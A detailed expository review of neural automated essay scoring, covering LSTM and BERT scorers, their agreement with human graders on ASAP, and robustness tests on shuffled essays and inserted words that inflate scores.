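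Suppose an essay has three paragraphs of 100 words each, and the LSTM's memory loses nearly all trace of earlier text within ten words. Reversing the paragraphs changes the states for about ten words at the start of each paragraph, or about 30 words in total, and the other 270 states barely change. Even if each of the 30 states changed by 0.2 in the same direction, the average over all 300 would move by only 0.02.

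Order would affect the score more if the network had a longer memory, but training on these essays did little to develop one. Students wrote them in a more or less sensible order, so scrambled order alone hardly ever explained a low grade. The LSTM is still more sensitive to order than a bag of words, especially within a phrase. Later researchers tested such scorers on shuffled essays, and some added layers designed to track coherence.

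Using only the LSTM's final state would make the grade depend on the whole sequence. Taghipour and Ng found that this worked worse than averaging all the states, presumably because several hundred words have to pass through the memory before the model gives a grade. Liu and colleagues ran an LSTM over sentence vectors, which reduced the sequence to a few dozen steps at most, and found that the final state did better than the average.

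### Embeddings that know about spelling

Alikaniotis and colleagues wanted the embeddings themselves to carry information about grades. Ordinary embeddings place "computer" next to "copmuter", because students use both in the same contexts. But "copmuter" turns up mostly in weaker essays. The researchers therefore gave the small network in the guessing game a second task, predicting the grade of the essay that each stretch of text came from. Training minimized a weighted sum of the two errors:

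$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{context}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{score}}$$

The resulting score-specific embeddings still relate the two spellings but place them farther apart. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.1, so the grades got nine times the weight of the context. With $\alpha$ at 1, which leaves out the grades, the rank correlation with human scores dropped to .15.

An LSTM then read the essay in both directions, and a regression on its last states gave the score. The best version correlated at .96 with human scores and had a QWK of .96, compared with .77 and .75 for a program with hand-made features. These figures are far higher than Taghipour and Ng's but not directly comparable, because the researchers pooled all eight prompts on their original scales. Half of the prompts have a median score of 1 or 2, while prompt 8 has a median of 36.

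A program that ignored the writing and gave every essay the median score for its prompt would correlate at about .94 with human scores. This estimate uses the medians and numbers of essays that Dong and Zhang list, and assumes that the standard deviation on each prompt is a sixth of its score range. A network can easily learn to score essays this way, because an essay's vocabulary usually reveals which prompt it answers. Most of the .96 could therefore come from recognizing the prompt, and the feature-based program, at .77, was evidently a weak baseline under these conditions.

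The same problem affects the researchers' check on length. They concluded that essay length had no strong effect because it correlated at only .30 with the scores. But that correlation combines eight tasks with different lengths and scales, so it doesn't measure how strongly length predicts the grade among essays on one prompt.

### Sentences first, then the essay

Treating an essay as one string of words ignores its division into sentences. Dong and Zhang's network uses two convolution layers. The first turns the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and the second turns the sentence vectors into an essay vector. The network reached a QWK of .734, compared with .725 for EASE's features with the better of two regression methods.

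Its advantage was larger when graded essays were scarce. In four experiments, Dong and Zhang trained on one prompt and then added a small number of graded essays from another:

| Graded essays from the new prompt | Adapted EASE features, average QWK | Two-layer convolution, average QWK |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | .386 | .598 |
| 100 | .612 | .640 |

Many of EASE's features are words that separate good essays from bad ones on a particular prompt, and they stop being useful on a new prompt. The network needed fewer essays from the new prompt to do reasonably well, but even with 100 it stayed below the customary threshold of .70.

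In Dong, Zhang and Yang (2017), in *Attention-based Recurrent Convolutional Neural Network for Automatic Essay Scoring*, an LSTM replaced the upper convolution layer and attention pooling replaced the plain average. Attention pooling is a weighted average whose weights the network computes for each essay. For sentence states $h_1, \dots, h_n$,

$$a_i = \tanh(W_a h_i + b_a), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{w \cdot a_i}}{\sum_j e^{w \cdot a_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

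The $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and a sentence with a larger $\alpha_i$ contributes more to the essay vector $o$. The same method combines the words within each sentence. Dong and colleagues compared several designs on the same data splits that Taghipour and Ng had used:

| Design | Plain average | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM over all the words | .742 | .731 |
| Convolution for sentences, convolution for the essay | .734 | not reported |
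| LSTM for sentences, LSTM for the essay | .758 | .762 |
| Convolution for sentences, LSTM for the essay | .759 | .764 |

Attention over several hundred words lowered the scores, and attention over sentences raised them by about 0.005. Most of the gain came from the two-level design with an LSTM on top. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because an LSTM can learn global information such as the coherence between sentences.

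Their results for individual prompts don't support that explanation. On prompt 8, a set of 723 long stories, the best network raised QWK from the word-level LSTM's .527 to .705. On the other seven prompts, the word-level LSTM averages .773 and the best network .772, so the entire improvement comes from prompt 8. On the two persuasive prompts, where connected reasoning ought to matter most, the scores went from .818 to .822 and from .688 to .682. The best network was better at handling long texts, but there is no sign in these figures that it was better at judging arguments.

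### What was lost, and what the networks used

A reader could inspect PEG's weights and e-rater's features. The network that Dong and colleagues describe has more than 300,000 parameters, about 200,000 of them in the embeddings, and none has a meaning a teacher could discuss. For most prompts, the network learned these parameters from about 1,000 graded essays. Li and Ng point out that researchers in the feature era could remove a feature and see what happened, which taught them something about essays as well as about the program.

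Attention weights seemed to show part of what these networks learned. Dong and colleagues report weights of .176, .204, .197, .213 and .212 for the five sentences of an answer about why an author ends a story as she does. These are very close to a plain average, which would weight each sentence .200, but Dong and colleagues argue that the network found the key sentences, since the last two give the strongest support. In an essay about laughter, the five-word phrases with the most weight were those closest to the topic, which suggests that the network was sensitive to content words.

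Alikaniotis and colleagues measured how much each word's embedding would have to change for the network to give an essay the highest possible score, and then the lowest. They counted a word as good if it needed little change for a high score. The method rated correct punctuation and well-formed phrases as good and caught errors such as "Being patience", but it also marked down a correct use of "satisfied" and did poorly with names. All the examples concern wording, and none shows the network responding to a reason that fails to support a claim.

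Length is another likely influence, even though the network averages over all the words. If a memory entry grows by 0.01 with every word and its output gate stays fully open, the average state is about 0.44 for a 100-word essay and 0.77 for a 300-word one. The network can therefore learn to count words without being given a word count. Li and Ng warn that length often confounds scores on ASAP.

Liu and colleagues argue that the networks made poor use of length and errors. They trained one scorer on an LSTM over sentence vectors and another on hand-made features: grammar errors, essay length, the number of clauses, vocabulary size, and the mean and variance of word and sentence length. Several of these resemble Page's proxes. The LSTM alone reached a QWK of .730 and the features alone .718, but together they reached .773. The network had evidently missed much of the information in simple counts,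 or had learned it too unreliably from so few essays.

A newer system that still uses an LSTM provides evidence that high agreement doesn't require much cohesion. In *Automated essay scoring with SBERT embeddings and LSTM-Attention networks*, Nie (2025) removed the stop words from the ASAP essays before scoring them. Stop words normally include "because", "but" and "they", so removing them deletes much of an essay's cohesion. With embeddings from a model related to BERT, an LSTM and attention, the system still averaged a QWK of .79 over ten random divisions of the data. A plain LSTM got .47 in the same study, which shows how much the embeddings contributed. Nie's table also puts Dong and Zhang's network at .44, so these figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

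### How the scores look now

The LSTM results of 2016 and 2017 are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers soon replaced these networks with fine-tuned versions of BERT and its relatives. *Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average QWK of .803 on the same data splits. Its large language model was trained on the graded essays by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for scores close to the human ones. That result is .042 above Taghipour and Ng's best, after a decade in which models grew much larger. GPT-4, given only instructions, scored .415 and .474 in two earlier studies that the paper cites, well below the LSTMs.

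Scores may have risen slowly partly because the corpus leaves little room to distinguish better models. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) describes the original ASAP data as possibly saturated and uses a newer collection. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates how much room remains. On prompt 1, two human raters agree at .721. Their reliability limits a perfect scorer to about .915 against the official grade, which is the sum of the two raters' scores. The best model that Uto lists for that prompt reaches .856, and Taghipour and Ng's LSTMs had already reached .808.

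## Did BERT beat hand-made features?

An LSTM scorer starts with embeddings for single words and has to learn how to combine them from about 1,000 graded essays per prompt. Google trained the whole BERT network on more than 3 billion words of ordinary text before releasing it in late 2018, so essay-scoring researchers only had to adapt it. BERT soon led the rankings on many other language tasks, but on ASAP researchers took about two years to move it clearly ahead of the LSTMs. In a 2026 comparison, hand-made features performed best again.

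### Self-attention

BERT is a transformer, a kind of network that replaces the LSTM's running memory with self-attention. Rodriguez, Jafari and Ormerod (2019), in *Language models and Automated Essay Scoring*, explain the method. The network multiplies each word's embedding by three sets of learned weights, which gives the word three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then compares each word's query with every word's key and uses the results to mix the values:

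$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.

If we consider only "computer", "Rosa" and "it" in the sentence "The computer froze, so Rosa restarted it", multiplying the query of "it" by the three keys might give 6, 2 and 4. If each key has four numbers, dividing by √4 gives 3, 1 and 2, which softmax turns into weights of .67, .09 and .24. The new vector for "it" is therefore 67% the value of "computer", 9% the value of "Rosa" and 24% its own. This links "it" to "computer", which is roughly the job that Page planned for his REFER routine, but the network has to learn parameters that produce such a link.

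BERT relates two words with the same calculation even if they are 300 words apart, whereas an LSTM would have to carry information about the first word through 300 updates of its memory. The standard version of BERT does 12 of these calculations side by side in each of its 12 layers. It has about 110 million parameters, compared with about 300,000 in Dong and colleagues' network.

The attention formula ignores word order, so on its own it would give each word the same vector however the text was scrambled. BERT therefore adds to each word's embedding a second vector that depends only on the word's position. With this, a BERT model can score a scrambled essay differently from the original, but training it to predict grades doesn't ensure that it will.

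### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining needs no graded essays. The training program hides 15% of the words in a text, and the network learns to guess them from the words on both sides. It also learns to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original text, when half of the pairs have a random second sentence. This task is the only part of BERT's training that directly concerns how sentences connect. But a random sentence is usually about something else, so the network can probably do well by matching topics. Later researchers got equal or better results without this task.

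BERT also handles unusual words, such as the misspelling "copmuter", better than Taghipour and Ng's LSTM did. BERT breaks them into pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,500, whereas the LSTM replaced every rare word with the same "unknown" symbol.

To adapt BERT to grading, researchers put a marker with no meaning of its own at the start of each essay. Self-attention mixes information from the whole text into the marker's vector of 768 numbers. A new output layer with only 769 parameters turns this vector into a grade between 0 and 1, using the same formula as the last layer of Taghipour and Ng's scorer. Fine-tuning on graded essays adjusts these parameters, and usually BERT's own weights too, to reduce the squared error.

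### The 512-token limit

Standard BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) because it has learned embeddings for only 512 positions. A longer limit would require much more computation because self-attention compares every token with every other. This takes about 262,000 comparisons for 512 tokens, and doubling the length quadruples the number.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Use of BERT for Automated Essay Scoring*, calculated the input length needed to cover 90% of the essays on each ASAP prompt. It was 649 tokens for prompt 1, 704 for prompt 2 and 1,077 for prompt 8, but no more than 371 for the others. BERT's 512-token limit therefore mainly affects the two persuasive prompts (1 and 2) and the stories about laughter (8).

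Rodriguez and colleagues split long essays into overlapping sections, scored each one and averaged the results. Cutting essays short gave similar agreement, but they thought it could be unethical to ignore part of a student's work. With their method, BERT still never compares the opening of a very long essay with its ending, so it can't detect a conclusion that contradicts the introduction.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2020) cut the essays to 512 tokens in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring Performance via Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models*. On prompt 8, their best scorer reached a QWK of .743 using the first 512 tokens and .745 using the last 512. The two extracts overlap (in a 700-token essay they share 324 tokens), but the first lacks the end of the story and the second lacks the beginning. The similar results suggest that the scorer depended little on how a story began or ended.

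Giving the model the whole essay didn't help by itself either. Wang and colleagues tried Longformer, a transformer that accepts 4,096 tokens because most of them attend only to their neighbors. It averaged .746 on ASAP, while plain BERT averaged .760 on shortened essays.

### Early tests

In Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments, BERT averaged a QWK of .748 on ASAP. XLNet, a similar transformer with a different pretraining method, scored .743, and Taghipour and Ng's single LSTM had scored .746 on the same data splits. Combining 12 transformers raised the average to .758, still below the combined LSTMs' .761. All of these beat the version of EASE that Rodriguez and colleagues used, which scored .699. They thought essay scoring might have reached its ceiling, at least for the time being.

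They also tried removing stop words, as Nie later did, which lowered BERT's average on the development essays by 0.9%. Keeping only three of BERT's 12 layers lowered the average by 0.6%, but doing both raised it by 0.15%. BERT could evidently predict grades about as well with a quarter of its layers and without many of the words that make an essay cohesive.

Mayfield and Black (2020), in *Should You Fine-Tune BERT for Automated Essay Scoring?*, asked whether the results justified the computing cost. They compared BERT with a simple classifier that records which words, word pairs, short character strings and sequences of parts of speech an essay contains. They used ASAP prompts 2 to 6 and left out the three prompts with long score scales. These are the average QWK values, with the total time for computing features, training and scoring on all five prompts:

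| Scorer | Average QWK | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | .758 | 2 minutes |
| BERT without fine-tuning | .688 | 4 minutes |
| DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT | .754 | 35 minutes |
| BERT, short training schedule | .754 | 52 minutes |
| BERT, longer training schedule | .750 | 3.2 hours |

BERT's biggest gain over the simple classifier was .04, on prompt 4. On prompt 2, which has the longest essays of the five, BERT did .05 worse, perhaps because its input left out the ends of some essays. Mayfield and Black concluded that transformers were unnecessary for scoring alone.

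Their verdict on accuracy was fair for 2020, but their objection to BERT's computing demands is weaker. The 52 minutes included training 25 separate models and scoring about 8,900 essays, and the scoring took just over three minutes. That is little computing time for an examination board, but an obstacle for a school without a suitable graphics processor. BERT also needs much less computation than its newer rivals. *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (2026) describes a BERT-based scorer with about 134 million parameters that processes each essay of about 500 tokens once. A general language model with 8 billion parameters, prompted with 20 graded examples, had to process about 10,000 tokens per essay.

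### Teaching BERT to rank

Yang and colleagues found a better way to train BERT than with squared error alone, which ignores the order of the essays. If two essays deserve 0.5 and 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale, a scorer that gives them 0.6 and 0.7 has the same squared error as one that gives them 0.6 and 0.5, but only the first scorer ranks the better essay higher.

Their system, R2BERT, therefore adds a ranking error. For each small batch of essays, it converts the scores into the probability that each essay is the best:

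$$P(j) = \frac{\Phi(s_j)}{\sum_k \Phi(s_k)}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of essay $j$ and $\Phi$ is any increasing function with positive values. The ranking error $L_r$ measures how far the probabilities from BERT's scores are from those that the human grades imply. The total error combines it with the squared error $L_m$:

$$L = \tau_e L_m + (1-\tau_e)L_r$$

With the settings Yang and colleagues used, the weight $\tau_e$ rises from below .01 in the first 10 of the 30 passes through the data to above .99 in the last 10. So BERT first learns to put essays in order, and then to give them the right grades.

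R2BERT averaged .794, compared with .768 when trained with squared error alone and .756 with ranking alone. It was clearly ahead of the LSTMs, but only slightly ahead of a 2018 program by Cozma and colleagues that had no neural network and averaged .785. That program compares essays by the character strings they share and by how many of their words fall into each of 500 clusters of related words. It scored higher than R2BERT on the two persuasive prompts, by .845 to .817 and .729 to .719, while R2BERT scored higher on the stories and the answers about texts.

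Yang and colleagues also show that "because", "and" and "even" were among the words that got the most attention in one of the computer letters. They interpret this as a sign that BERT captures the logical structure of an argument. But attention to a word doesn't show that the grade depends on it, and Rodriguez and colleagues had removed stop words with little loss in performance. In *EXPATS*, Manabe and Hagiwara (2021) estimated more directly how strongly each word influences the score. In their examples, typing errors had the most influence in an essay with a low score, and rare words such as "predators" had the most influence in essays with high scores. Spelling errors and uncommon words were already among the proxes Page used in the 1960s.

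### Why plain BERT lagged

Wang and colleagues give three reasons why plain BERT had not beaten the best LSTMs. Pretraining mostly captures features of sentences rather than whole essays, there are too few graded essays for fine-tuning, and squared error does not measure how grades relate to each other across a group of essays.

To address the first problem, their scorer represents each essay in three ways. One is the usual vector of the marker at the start. Another takes the largest value among all the tokens for each of the 768 numbers. For the third, the program cuts the essay into short segments, runs BERT on each, and passes the segment vectors in order through an LSTM. They tested each addition in turn:

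| Scorer | Average QWK on ASAP |
|---|---|
| Whole-essay vector only | .760 |
| Whole essay and tokens | .768 |
| Whole essay, tokens and segments | .782 |
| The same, with earlier training on essays from the other prompts | .788 |
| The same, with extra error measures and a method that reduces overfitting | .791 |

The biggest gain, .014, came from the segments. This supports the first explanation, though the segments also let the scorer use parts of long essays that BERT had missed. The essays from other prompts added only .006, which weakly supports the second. The new error measures added .002, whereas ranking had added .026 in Yang and colleagues' work, so the evidence for the third is mixed.

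### Adding the old features to BERT

Uto, Xie and Ueno (2020), in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Handcrafted Features*, instead gave BERT the kind of information that earlier scorers had used. They attached 25 numbers to the essay vector just before the output layer, including counts of words, commas, nouns and spelling errors, and scores from several readability formulas. This added only 25 weights to the model. The features alone averaged .702 and BERT alone .711, but together they averaged .801, which was higher than R2BERT's average.

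Three prompts on which BERT had done badly account for 83% of that gain. On prompt 2, for example, BERT rose from .391 to .651, but Rodriguez and colleagues' plain BERT had scored .680 there. The gain is smaller when BERT starts from a higher score. In *Automated Essay Scoring Using Grammatical Variety and Errors with Multi-Task Learning*, Doi, Sudoh and Nakamura (2024) gave BERT a list showing which of 256 grammatical constructions each student had used. They also trained it to predict grammar scores, and the average rose from .760 to .775.

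The five groups' average QWK values on ASAP show how much depends on the starting point:

| Study | Plain BERT | Best version | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | .748 | .758 | Averaging with other transformers |
| Yang and colleagues | .768 | .794 | Ranking |
| Uto and colleagues | .711 | .801 | Hand-made features |
| Wang and colleagues | .760 | .791 | Token and segment views |
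| Doi and colleagues | .760 | .775 | Grammar |

Plain BERT scored from .711 to .768 depending on who trained it. That range of .057 is wider than the gain any group except Uto's achieved. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt R2BERT, it scored lower than published. A difference of .01 between two of these systems is therefore weak evidence of which design is better.

The extra features add information about length, vocabulary and errors, but almost none about how ideas connect. The one that comes closest to measuring those connections among Uto and colleagues' 25 features is a count of conjunctions, whose weight was positive on some prompts and negative on others.

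### The 2026 comparison

In *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (January 2026) compared the approaches on a larger collection, the 17,307 argumentative essays that the Automated Essay Scoring 2.0 contest released for training. They trained on 13,845 essays, used 1,731 to choose settings and tested on the remaining 1,731. They also submitted the scorers to Kaggle, the contest's website, which tests entries on hidden essays.

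The researchers fine-tuned BERT and three relatives on the first 512 tokens of each essay. They also took embeddings from several transformers, including Longformer, and trained a second model on the combined embeddings. The third approach used hand-made features of the full text: the lengths of paragraphs, sentences and words, spelling errors, and word counts weighted much as in content vector analysis. It combined the grade predictions of three models by voting. One was a neural network, and the other two used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

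| Scorer | QWK, researchers' test set | QWK, Kaggle's test set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | .760 | .767 |
| RoBERTa | .760 | .793 |
| DistilBERT | .769 | .756 |
| DeBERTaV3 | .790 | .784 |
| Combined transformer embeddings | .815 | .807 |
| Hand-made features | .822 | .840 |

Hand-made features scored higher than the combined embeddings on both test sets, although Wang, Hua and colleagues present the embeddings as their main contribution. The lead of .007 on the first set could easily be chance with 1,731 essays. The .033 lead on Kaggle's essays is more convincing.

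The comparison put the transformers at somewhat of a disadvantage. Each was trained for only three passes over the essays, all with the same settings, and couldn't use anything beyond 512 tokens. The token limit matters less than the study's focus on long essays suggests, since only 2,969 of the 17,307 essays (17%) have more than 500 words. Better-tuned transformers did much better in the contest, where the top five entries scored between .827 and .833. The second-placed entry combined five DeBERTa models with hand-made features.

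BERT and related models beat the features of the EASE era, and the best ASAP results came from careful training or from adding hand-made features. But a feature-based scorer trained with modern methods could still match or beat them, without any feature designed to measure whether one idea follows from another.

### New prompts

All the ASAP results above come from within-prompt scoring, and the 2026 study drew its training and test essays from a single collection. None of these results shows how well a fine-tuned scorer would grade answers to a new question. Mayfield and Black call the failure of prompt-specific models on new topics a major challenge, but they didn't measure it for BERT.

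The closest evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues gained .006 by adding essays on other prompts, but they already had about 1,000 graded essays on the prompt itself, so their result doesn't show what BERT could do without those. With few graded essays, the best scorer in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* reached a QWK of only .586, well below the customary threshold of .70.

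Mayfield and Black nevertheless thought transformers might be worth using on new prompts. A word-counting scorer must learn from graded answers which words a good answer contains, while BERT may already have learned relevant facts in pretraining. They expected this to help most with short answers about content, where a grader must judge whether a statement is correct.

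## Do LSTM and BERT scorers notice when an essay stops making sense?

An LSTM processes words in sequence and BERT encodes each word's position, so either could in principle give a lower score to an essay whose sentences are out of order. Agreement with human graders can't show whether they do. Students who are good at one writing skill tend to be good at others, so a scorer could match the graders without measuring coherence.

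Researchers therefore test scorers by damaging essays on purpose. The simplest test shuffles an essay's sentences. If the passage about Rosa opened with "She now sees her sister daily", for example, a reader would not know who "she" was. Because the words stay the same, PEG and the bag-of-words scorers cannot detect the damage, and any change in a neural scorer's grade must come from the order.

### Shuffled essays

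In *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018) tested Taghipour and Ng's LSTM on 2,081 high-scoring ASAP essays, which they assumed to be coherent, and ten shuffled copies of each. The LSTM ranked an original above one of its own copies 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

They also trained a second network to detect broken order:

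1. An LSTM turns each sentence into a vector.
2. The program joins the vectors of every three consecutive sentences into a window, so an essay of 20 sentences has 18 windows.
3. A convolution filter and an output layer give each window a score between 0 and 1. In training, windows from original essays count as 1 and windows from shuffled copies as 0.
4. The essay's coherence score is the average over its windows.

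This network ranked original essays above their own shuffled copies 94.6% of the time. It is less sensitive to larger-scale disorder. Reversing the order of four five-sentence paragraphs would leave 12 of the 18 windows unchanged, because each lies inside a single paragraph.

Farag and colleagues then trained the two networks together, with shared word embeddings. In training, a shuffled copy of an essay kept the original's essay score but got a coherence score of 0. A large gap between the two predicted scores therefore suggests shuffling, and the program gives such an essay a zero.

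Also giving the shuffled copies an essay score of 0 lowered QWK on real essays from .724 to .449. The training set had four shuffled copies of each high-scoring essay. If the original deserves 0.9 and the copies 0, a scorer that can't tell them apart minimizes squared error by giving all five the average, 0.18, so good real essays get very low scores.

| Scorer | QWK on real essays | Original ranked above its own shuffled copies | Original ranked above shuffled copies of any essay |
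|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone | .739 | 43.0% | 47.3% |
| Entity grid alone | not applicable | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| Coherence network alone | not applicable | 94.6% | 68.9% |
| Both networks, trained separately and then combined | .719 | 61.4% | 56.7% |
| Both networks, trained together | .724 | 77.0% | 77.7% |

Joint training detected far more shuffled essays than the LSTM did, with a small and statistically insignificant drop in agreement. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of real essays. Its threshold probably limited its success. The threshold was the average gap between the two scores on shuffled essays, so roughly half of those essays would fall below it and keep their high scores. If the LSTM ranked that half no better than chance, the overall success rate would be about 75%, close to the 77% that joint training achieved.

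### Coherence features that learn only from grades

Tay, Phan and colleagues (2017), in *SkipFlow*, tried to build coherence into the scorer without any shuffled essays. Their LSTM processes the essay as usual, and the program compares its states at points a fixed distance apart. With a distance of 100 words, it compares the state at word 3 with the one at word 103, then word 103 with word 203, and so on. In the simpler of two versions, the similarity of states $a$ and $b$ is

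$$s(a,b) = a^{\top} M b$$

where $M$ is a table of learned weights. If $M$ had ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this would be the sum of products on top of the cosine formula. Training can also relate different entries of the two states to each other. The better version uses several such tables and squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The similarities join the averaged states as input to the layers that produce the grade.

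SkipFlow averaged a QWK of .764 on ASAP, compared with .746 for Taghipour and Ng's single LSTM. Tay and colleagues call its similarities between LSTM states "neural coherence features", but the network learned them only from grades. They suggest the gain may also arise because comparing distant states reduces the LSTM's need to carry information across a long essay. They did not test SkipFlow on shuffled essays.

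*Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh et al., 2021) tested scorers on essays with their sentences shuffled. Shuffling changed SkipFlow's scores by 10%, but about half of the essays whose scores changed got a higher score. SkipFlow's similarity features evidently respond to sentence order, but they don't consistently lower the grade of a disordered essay.

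### Scoring coherence and relevance first

Liu and colleagues added two more scores to the first stage of their two-stage scorer, which combined an LSTM with hand-made features. An LSTM over sentence vectors learned a coherence score from real essays, labeled with their human grades, and shuffled copies, labeled 0. Another LSTM learned a relevance score from the sentences of the prompt followed by those of the essay. Its training examples included essays written for other prompts, also labeled 0. The second stage combined all the first-stage scores with the hand-made features.

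They then added damaged essays to the test set, one for every real essay, and counted 0 as the correct grade for each. The resulting QWK values were:

| Scorer | Shuffled essays added | Off-topic essays added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM grade only | .119 | .169 | .160 |
| Hand-made features only | .128 | .178 | .060 |
| Full system | .651 | .883 | .709 |

The full system did best on off-topic essays. Its relevance network needed only 3 passes through the training data, while the coherence network needed 120. But the off-topic essays answered different ASAP prompts, so vocabulary alone could identify most of them. A letter about computers that ignored the question would be much harder to detect.

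### What grade does a shuffled essay deserve?

The very low figures for the simpler scorers depend on the assumption that a shuffled essay deserves a zero. Suppose a program grades every real essay perfectly but ignores sentence order, so each shuffled copy gets its original's grade. Suppose also that real grades average 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2. The program's QWK then depends heavily on the "correct" grade for the copies:

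| Correct grade for a shuffled copy | Average squared disagreement | Expected by chance | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24 | .17 |
| 24% below the original's grade | 1.15 | 8.19 | .86 |

Under Liu and colleagues' assumption, a fairly accurate scorer that ignored order would therefore get a QWK of roughly .119. That score is weak evidence of how badly the scorer would misjudge a real student's disorganized essay.

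In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) asked 200 people to score altered essays. Some saw the original's score before they graded the altered version, and others graded both. Shuffling lowered scores by an average of 24.2%, with about 69% of participants lowering the score and 15% raising it. Grammar errors lowered scores by 39.5% and inserted song lyrics by 32.8%.

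These participants were not trained raters, and comparing two versions of an essay draws attention to the damage. Still, the survey is better evidence than an assumed zero. Expert grades are scarce. Farag and colleagues mention an earlier set of shuffled essays that an expert had graded, but it contained only 12 texts.

Many shuffled essays probably don't deserve a zero. An ASAP answer about a text may have only four or five sentences. Four sentences can be ordered in 24 ways, some of which may read fairly well. Under the rubric, answers to these prompts also earn credit mainly for understanding the text, which a reader could still recognize in a shuffled answer.

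### Overstable and oversensitive

Singla and colleagues call a scorer overstable if large changes to an essay barely affect its score, and oversensitive if small changes affect it greatly. They tested SkipFlow, a BERT-based scorer, and a memory network that compares an essay with stored graded examples. They ran each scorer on 100 essays from each of the eight ASAP prompts.

Shuffling sentences changed the memory network's scores by 2% and the BERT scorer's by 3%. Shuffling the words had similarly small effects. The researchers also ranked each essay's words by their contribution to the score, using a method called integrated gradients. It compares the essay $x$ with an empty input $b$ and gives word entry $i$ the share

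$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(b+\alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the scorer. The method moves gradually from the empty input to the full essay and adds up how much each entry affects the score along the way. For a weighted sum like PEG's, the result is simply each number times its weight.

When the researchers deleted the words that contributed least, the BERT scorer kept at least 95% of its original QWK with a quarter of the words gone. The other two scorers kept that much with even more words deleted. The deleted words came from all over the essay, so the remaining text was often ungrammatical.

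To test for oversensitivity, the researchers searched for short strings of words that would raise the score of almost any essay. They started with "the" repeated several times and then swapped in whichever words raised the score most. The search requires access to the scorer's internal weights, but a student could memorize the result. These are the shares of essays whose scores rose, as ranges across five prompts:

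| Scorer | 3 words added | 20 words added |
|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | 43–100% | 67–100% |
| Memory network | 41–89% | 71–100% |
| BERT | 46–89% | 61–95% |

On prompt 5, adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's scores by an average of half the scale. That prompt asks about the mood of a memoir, so a good answer might well contain these words. Singla and colleagues found that many effective words were rare in the training essays and occurred mostly with one grade. On prompt 4, for example, "homesickness" was associated with the top grade and the misspelling "conclution" with the lowest. The scorers had learned associations between words and grades like those that content vector analysis computes explicitly, but a few words could affect their scores far more.

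Two expert raters compared 50 altered essays from each test with the originals. They agreed that every shuffled or shortened essay should score lower than its original. They were not asked how much lower, so their judgments support lowering the scores but not by any particular amount.

### Word order inside sentences

Singla and colleagues concluded that the scorers behaved like bag-of-words models. That is too broad for a fine-tuned BERT. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on TOEFL essays graded low, medium or high. They turned the models' probabilities for the three levels into a score from 1 to 5, so that even a slight change in confidence would register. They then altered 1,100 test essays in several ways:

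| Alteration | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell 30% of the words in half of the sentences | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.92 |
| Swap 30% of the words in half of the sentences | −1.26 | −1.13 | −1.24 |
| Shuffle the sentences within each paragraph | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Shuffle the sentences across the whole essay | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Swapping words lowered scores by more than a point, a drop that a bag-of-words scorer could not produce because each essay's vocabulary stayed the same. Moving whole sentences barely changed the scores. The models had learned to respond to word order within a sentence, where disorder looks like bad grammar, but hardly at all to the order of sentences. The same pattern appeared in essays by English learners in American schools.

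The BERT scorer that Singla and colleagues tested may have responded less to word order because its main version used BERT's existing vectors without fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also note that integrated gradients scores words one at a time and can miss effects that depend on several words.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a large language model. Trained on a few hundred graded essays, it agreed with human graders about as well as BERT did, and most versions deducted 0.1 to 0.2 points when sentences were shuffled. The researchers collected no human scores for the shuffled essays, so it isn't clear whether even that deduction is large enough.

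*PaSTO-GNN* (Alhothali, 2026) has a layer specifically for sentence order. It uses a fine-tuned RoBERTa to represent each sentence, links neighboring and similar sentences in a graph, and passes the results in order through a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. The full system had a QWK of .833 on essays from the newer ASAP 2.0 collection, after its scores were adjusted on the same essays. Removing the recurrent layer cut this to .659, while removing the graph layers left it at .832.

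The large drop is weak evidence that the scorer judges how ideas follow from one another. A plain RoBERTa model with no separate layer for sentence order scored .804 in the same comparison, far above the version without the recurrent layer, so removing that layer evidently just left a poor scorer. Alhothali did not test the system on shuffled essays.

### Training on damaged essays, or flagging them

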